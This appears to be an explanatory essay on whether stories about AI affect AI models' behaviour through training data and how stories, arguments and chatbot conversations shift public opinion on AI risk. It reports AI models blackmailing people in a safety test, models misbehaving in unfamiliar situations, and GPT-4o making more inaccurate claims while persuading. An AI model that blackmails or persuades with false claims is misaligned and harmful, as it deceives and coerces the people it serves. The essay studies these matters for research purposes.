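Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, its public summary, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in this test. That can't all be credited to the stories, because Haiku 4.5 had trained on scenarios resembling the test, and Anthropic applied the newer methods only from Opus 4.5 onwards. Sonnet 4.5 had the same kind of training as Haiku 4.5 and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. The later models' perfect scores apply only to this test, as Mythos 5's behaviour in July 2026 showed.

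### Changing only the text about AI

The best evidence on whether text about AI affects a model's behaviour comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). It compared four versions of a fairly small language model that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. One was trained on ordinary internet text. Another was trained on text with most of the material about AI removed, including passages about villains such as HAL. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behave badly for one version and well for the other. The documents imitated research papers, news articles, science-fiction passages and film plots.

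The researchers then described situations to each model and had it choose between a good action and a bad one. Some situations matched those in the artificial documents, and others were new. The table gives the share of bad choices before any post-training.

| What the model read about AI | Questions matching the added documents | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
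| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Training on less text about AI clearly led to fewer bad choices than training on the usual amount. But the researchers removed news, research and discussion of AI along with the fiction, so the study can't show how much of the difference was due to stories. It also measured which of two options small models picked, which is much easier to study than what a large model does with a company's email.

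The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. The model trained on ordinary text did only slightly better than random choice, which would be bad 50% of the time. Adding bad examples moved it to about 50% on the matching questions and made no difference on the new ones. Adding good examples made it strongly favor good choices on both. This suggests that ordinary text may fail to show models clearly how a good AI behaves, more than it teaches them to behave badly.

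Tice and colleagues then put all four models through the same post-training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained with good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model with extra bad examples now did better than the ordinary one too. The researchers suggest that training on clear examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away later. But some other ways of adding bad examples did cause lasting harm, so this result isn't a reason to add more of them.

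### Should people stop writing about dangerous AI?

Some critics conclude that people should talk less about dangerous AI, in case doing so brings it about. Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, was sceptical. He joked that if this were true, someone could make AI safe by writing a few thousand books about AI behaving well. Aaron Silverbook then proposed to do it, and Alexander's grants programme gave him $5,000 for about 5,000 novels, according to an account quoted in *Here's an Idea for You* (2025).

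Silverbook used AI to write the novels, and announced in *Silicon Morality Plays* that they were finished. The grant comes to a dollar a novel, compared with $2.5 million for the XPRIZE's one film. Silverbook says in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice* that the grant is only a "drop in the bucket" towards the cost of generating the text. The novels total roughly a billion tokens (words or pieces of words that models process), about a fifth of what Tice and colleagues added to the pretraining of one small model. They could therefore make up a useful part of a real experiment.

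Asking writers to stop would achieve far less. The filter in Tice's study removed about 46 billion tokens of text about AI. A frightening novel of 100,000 words is perhaps 130,000 tokens, or about three millionths of that, so one novelist stopping would make no noticeable difference. Even if every writer stopped, the existing stories would remain. The people who stopped would also include researchers and journalists whose warnings might help prevent a disaster.

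Developers decide what their models read. They can remove text, but adding good examples worked better in Tice's study and didn't require removing anything. Most of the benefit came from adding them in the last tenth of pretraining, so a company could improve an existing model without starting again. Average scores on seven standard tests fell by at most four percentage points. A few dozen companies could do this much more easily than millions of people could agree to stop writing about robots.

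The Next Web objects that the internet produces stories about evil AI faster than Anthropic can write stories about good AI. But Anthropic doesn't have to write as many, since good examples had a large effect in Tice's study when they made up only 1% of the text. A more serious worry is that some developers won't add hopeful stories, and their models will learn from whatever is on the internet. If Kokotajlo's argument about *AI 2027* is right, keeping frightening stories away from those models wouldn't make them safe either.

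## Experiments that compare stories with arguments

Experimenters can randomly assign people to get a story, an argument or neither, though they can't control which films people have already seen the way they can control what a language model reads. This lets them test Max Harms's claim that fiction can change minds more powerfully than non-fiction. Psychologists have often compared a story with no story, and sometimes a story with statistics, but hardly anyone has compared stories with statistics on the subject of AI.

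### Harms's five reasons

Most of the evidence for Harms's claim is self-reported, so he also gives five reasons to expect the claim to be true. The first is that detail makes a story feel more likely, as it did for Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters. He suspects people treat detail as a sign that the writer knows the subject.

Fiction also makes readers less defensive. Someone who meets an opposing view in an essay starts looking for its flaws, but doesn't feel the need to answer the same view when a character expresses it. Harms wrote several Chinese communists into his novel *Red Heart* and found he could try out ideas he would normally reject.

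Stories also hold attention longer. A reader may finish a 300-page thriller in a weekend, but most people never read that much dry non-fiction straight through. Harms has talked to many people without technical training who finished *AI 2027* but would never have got through a technical paper half as long.

His fourth reason is that authors can set up the world to suit their point. Experts disagree about whether some of today's AI models want power or are only playing a role. A novelist can write models that do want power and go straight to the consequences. Finally, stories appeal to emotion. Harms thinks far more people act on what feels exciting or funny than on data, and a good joke is easier to remember and pass on than a statistic.

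These are reasons to expect an effect, but they don't measure one. The fourth is also more a convenience for the author than a reason for readers to be convinced, since they can accept a premise while reading a novel and drop it afterwards.

Harms warns that all of these advantages, except perhaps the second, are "dual-use", because they help a false idea as much as a true one. In an embarrassing example of his own, he confidently told a new acquaintance at a party that the Disney corporation didn't own Disney World. He had read this in a science-fiction novel a few years earlier and come to remember it as a surprising fact. He advises writers to point out what they are unsure of and let readers think about it before revealing an answer in the plot.

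Psychologists have produced the same mistake in experiments. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes studies in which people read stories containing true and false information and then used both to answer a general-knowledge quiz. Readers relied less on this information when the story took place in a fantastic world, so science fiction may mislead people less than a realistic thriller does. But that protection may fade, since Markus Appel and Tobias Richter found in 2007 that a fictional story became more persuasive over two weeks, possibly because readers remembered its claims better than where they had read them.

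### Transportation

Psychologists call absorption in a story "transportation", and many of them think it explains how stories persuade. An absorbed reader is busy imagining the events and has little attention left for objections. In The Conversation's *Could the Hunger Games turn your teen into a revolutionary*, a narratologist says that how deeply readers lose themselves in a story is a major cause of how much their attitudes change.

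Researchers measure transportation with a questionnaire given straight after the story. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published the best-known one in 2000, and it now has a short version with six statements. Readers mark from 1 to 7 how far they agree that, for instance, they could picture themselves at the scene, or that "the narrative affected me emotionally", and their score is the average of these ratings.

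This evidence is limited because researchers can randomly assign which story people read, but not how absorbed they become in it. Someone who already worries about AI may be more easily absorbed by a novel about it, and will also report more worry afterwards. Absorption and worry would then rise together even if absorption had no effect. A better test would change absorption directly, for example by interrupting half the readers every few minutes.

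### How much a story changes

In a 2016 meta-analysis, Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard pooled the results of dozens of experiments and found that people who had been exposed to a story moved towards its message. The average correlation was 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour, although only five experiments measured behaviour.

A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation that two things have in common. Squaring 0.2 gives 0.04, so at that correlation, whether people got the story accounts for about 4% of the differences in their views.

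A correlation of 0.2 between reading a story and agreeing with its message is a larger effect than it sounds. Suppose half of a large group reads the story, and half of the whole group ends up agreeing with its message. The correlation then means that 60% of the readers agree and 40% of the non-readers do, a 20-point difference that few political advertisements come close to.

The real effect is probably smaller, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. Most of the experiments also measured people's views straight after the story, and compared the story with no message on the subject. They are good evidence that stories persuade, but provide little evidence about whether an argument would have persuaded people more.

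### Stories and statistics

Direct comparisons don't consistently favour stories or arguments. In a 2015 meta-analysis of health messages, Simon Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on people's intentions. One plausible reason is that smokers can learn how likely they are to get ill from a statistic, but can see someone quit in a story.

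Stories seem to have a clearer advantage in memory. The economists Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann asked people to guess how many of a product's reviews were positive. Some participants learned how many reviews in a sample were positive, while others read an account of one customer's experience. A day later, the statistic had lost 73% of its effect on people's guesses, compared with 32% for the story.

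That helps anyone who wants to persuade, but not necessarily the person being persuaded. People can learn very little about a product from one customer's experience, so those who remembered it best had retained the weaker evidence. A day is also a short delay, since someone who reads a novel about AI may not vote on the subject for years.

In one of the few comparisons involving robots, Appel and colleagues found that a robot seemed less eerie to people who had read a short story about it than to people who had read a leaflet about it, apparently because the story made the robot seem more human.

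### Experiments about AI

Researchers and campaigners have tested many ways of talking about AI risk, but most of their materials have no plot.

The closest thing to a comparison of stories with arguments is a survey of AI experts by Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* The experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading one of four short texts, which Field assigned at random. The texts were an explanation of the danger by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a vivid passage about the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a well-known warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk.

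Concern rose slightly overall, but Field found no significant difference between the readings. Experts rated Russell's explanation the most convincing. One respondent complained that a reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Field suggests that experts hold settled world views that one text can't shift. But only 87 of the 111 participants reached the questions after the reading, about 22 per text. With groups that small, Field could reliably detect only a difference about twice as large as the average effect of a story, so Aschenbrenner's vivid passage could have worked noticeably better or worse than Russell's argument without the difference showing up in the results.

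The experiment on identifiable victims used stories but did not compare them with a plain argument. Its most compelling story, which was also the most speculative, was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a test of arguments, with no stories for comparison. About 570 Americans took part in four polls, 500 of them in the main one. They estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one of eleven short arguments and estimated it again. In the main poll, 65% didn't change their answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average estimate rose about 1.3 percentage points from 24%.

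Even that small rise is hard to interpret. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which presented AI's contribution to music production as a threat to humanity. It ranked third from last in raising people's estimates, yet readers rated it the third most compelling. Many participants were apparently being polite or not reading closely. In an earlier poll, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. The least effective argument in the main poll was that experts are worried. A commenter points out that this argument gave 5% as an example of the experts' estimate, which may have pulled down the answers of people who started higher.

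Longer texts had clearer effects. For an Oxford master's dissertation, a student who posted the results under the name Johanna divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article about the risk of AI catastrophe (one frightening, one hopeful and one mixed), and the fourth was a control group. The frightening article raised the perceived risk most, with 9% of its readers giving existential risk the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for regulation. The hopeful one increased it slightly more than the others, but that difference could be due to chance. The texts were news-style articles about dangers and remedies, not stories. The study also used only one article of each kind, so other differences between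 them could have affected the results.

Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this with news headlines in three experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. According to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, disinformation and lost jobs, which worried them more than catastrophe throughout. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result doesn't settle whether such talk diverts funding or regulators' attention. The experiments also used headlines, which are very different from novels.

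People can accept that a risk is serious and still do nothing about it. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* summarises a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The test did not compare stories with arguments, but it points to a problem for experiments that do. If a story about a child harmed by a chatbot did better than an essay on extinction, the reason might be the subject rather than the form.

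The largest shift in a single sitting came from a live event. In March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes, answered a physicist's objections for about 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

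The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience didn't change their estimates. The rise in the median looks larger because people chose from broad ranges, so a few changed answers could move it into the next range. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs. The book includes the story of Sable, but Kestin and Soares describe the event as a discussion of arguments. There was no control group or follow-up, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Some may also have felt they ought to be more worried after listening to the speaker for an hour.

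Of the seven experiments, only the one on victims clearly used stories. Field's used one vivid scenario, and the other five tested arguments, articles, headlines, campaign messages and a talk. None of the seven directly supports the claim that stories are the best way to warn people about AI.

### Films

Appel and colleagues ran one of the few experiments with a whole science-fiction film. They showed 29 students *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends his care robot. Another 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about a man who says he has built a time machine. The students then answered questions about care robots, and again about two weeks later.

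Those who had seen the robot film had a much clearer idea of what such a robot could do, scoring a point higher on a five-point scale. Almost all of that difference remained two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use a robot or get one for a relative. The two films were equally absorbing, so a difference in transportation can't explain the results.

Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that such robots fit their principles, and students who felt that way were more willing to use one. These links are correlations, because the experiment did not randomise how clear the students' ideas were. With so few people, it could also have missed a moderate direct effect. Still, the result resembles the Budapest students' reports that films had shaped what they could picture more than what they believed.

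Dystopian films also seem to have changed opinions. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments with 971 people. Some read a passage from *The Hunger Games*, in which teenagers in a future dictatorship must fight to the death, and watched scenes from the film. They then rated from 0 to 100 how justified various actions are against an unjust government. Their average rating was 27 for armed rebellion, compared with 20 among people who had seen nothing, and 27 for violent protest, compared with 21. Views on peaceful civil disobedience hardly changed, and trust in politicians didn't fall. Violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which aren't about a dictatorship, had no significant effect.

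In the third experiment, Jones and Paris compared the fiction with true reports and footage of anti-government protests in Thailand in 2013 and 2014. They say in Good Authority that the real events had little effect, while the fiction made people more willing to justify violence. This is one of the best direct comparisons of invented and factual material, but the evidence is weaker than their summary suggests. The average score for justifying violent protest was 30 after the fiction, 23 after the news and 25 among people shown neither. The difference between fiction and news was statistically significant only on a test that looks for differences in one direction, and the difference between fiction and neither was not statistically significant.

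The two accounts differed in more than whether they were true. Suzanne Collins, who wrote *The Hunger Games*, could give her rebels a government that kills children for entertainment. Real protests are less clear-cut, and American students may have had little idea who was in the right in Bangkok. A novelist's freedom to invent, which Harms describes, may explain the result better than anything about how people process stories.

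Experiments with clips can't reproduce a national event like the broadcast of *The Day After*. On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched this television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed people before and after the broadcast, and William Adams and colleagues surveyed people by telephone around the same time. Both teams found little overall change in opinions on nuclear policy. Americans had been hearing about nuclear war for decades and about the film for weeks, so they may have learned little from watching it.

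The climate disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which a new ice age arrives within days, had mixed effects. Anthony Leiserowitz found that Americans who had seen it were more worried about global warming than those who hadn't, though worried people may have been more likely to see it. Thomas Lowe and colleagues avoided this problem by questioning British cinema-goers before and after the film. Afterwards, the viewers were more concerned about climate change but less inclined to believe that it would cause extreme events. A film about an AI takeover could easily make viewers more worried about AI but less inclined to believe that a takeover would happen.

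Young and Carpenter's experiment on killer robots gives another reason for caution, since a reminder of the films affected only devoted fans.

### Arguments in conversation

The best evidence against Harms comes from experiments with chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain talked with AI models about political issues for about nine minutes on average. The researchers told the models which side to argue for and gave each one a persuasion strategy chosen at random from eight. The strategies included telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, providing facts and evidence, and simply being as persuasive as possible.

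Facts moved opinion the most, by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. The second-best strategy beat the simple instruction by only 1.4 points, so storytelling can't have done better than that. The more checkable claims a model made, the more people changed their minds. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a second set of experiments, which compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The human persuaders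 said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts.

This is strong evidence that facts persuade people in conversation, contrary to the popular idea that people ignore them. It is much weaker evidence against the persuasive power of novels, because a chatbot's anecdote about hospital waiting times doesn't let people spend 300 pages with a character they care about. People in the 2026 experiments also chose their own strategies, so those who told stories may have differed in skill from those who gave facts.

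Persuading people with information is no safer than persuading them with fiction. In the 2025 experiments, when researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the 2026 experiments, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell them apart. Harms's warning that stories can spread falsehoods as effectively as truths therefore applies to arguments too, at least when a machine can produce them faster than anyone can check them.

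Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. In 2026, the researchers questioned people again five to ten months after their conversations. By then, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. No one has followed readers of a story about AI for that long.

### People have to be listening

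The participants in those experiments were paid to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose the subject themselves. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 Americans four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, whenever universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) came up naturally, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of it. The other groups had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of these people had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds on the same issue.

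The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the effects were about 1 percentage point for quiet persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. The quiet version failed largely because the subject seldom came up, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40% never saw one.

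On the same scale, a correlation of 0.2 is about 0.4 standard deviations, so the average story in Braddock and Dillard's meta-analysis had roughly as much effect as the open conversation. The comparison is very rough because the subjects and questions were different, but it gives no reason to think that either form is far more powerful than the other once somebody is paying attention.

This makes attention the strongest of Harms's five reasons. People pay to see films, while researchers had to pay people to consider the arguments. Suppose a conversation shifts each person's opinion by ten points and a film shifts each viewer's by only one. A film with 20 million viewers would then shift opinion as much in total as two million conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues argue similarly in their 2026 paper that reach varies far more than persuasiveness and can therefore matter more. But most novels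 and films reach very few people, and a writer can't count on producing a hit.

### The trial nobody has run

No published experiment seems to have presented the same content about AI as a story and as an argument, then questioned readers again months later. A good one would need several pairs of texts, since a single pair would mostly show which piece was better written. Both texts in a pair would make the same claims about a danger, at the same length. For example, the story might follow an engineer who discovers that her company's AI has been hiding its mistakes, while the argument would explain why a company might not notice. One group would read a story, another would read the matching argument, and a third would read something unrelated.

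Researchers would ask all participants how likely they think a disaster is, which policies they support and what reasons they can remember. They could also put the same harmless factual error in both versions, check later which readers still believed it, and then correct it. To test the claim about attention, they could offer the texts to another group, without paying them to finish, and record how far each person read.

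The follow-up would be the expensive part of the trial because the remaining effect could be very small. If a text initially moved people by 0.36 standard deviations and 14% of that effect remained, as it did for AI's arguments after five to ten months, the remaining effect would be about 0.05. Reliably detecting an effect that small takes more than 6,000 people in each group, and the difference between a story and an argument could be even smaller. A trial of this size is feasible, since Hackenburg and colleagues recruited more than four times as many people in total for their 2025 experiments.
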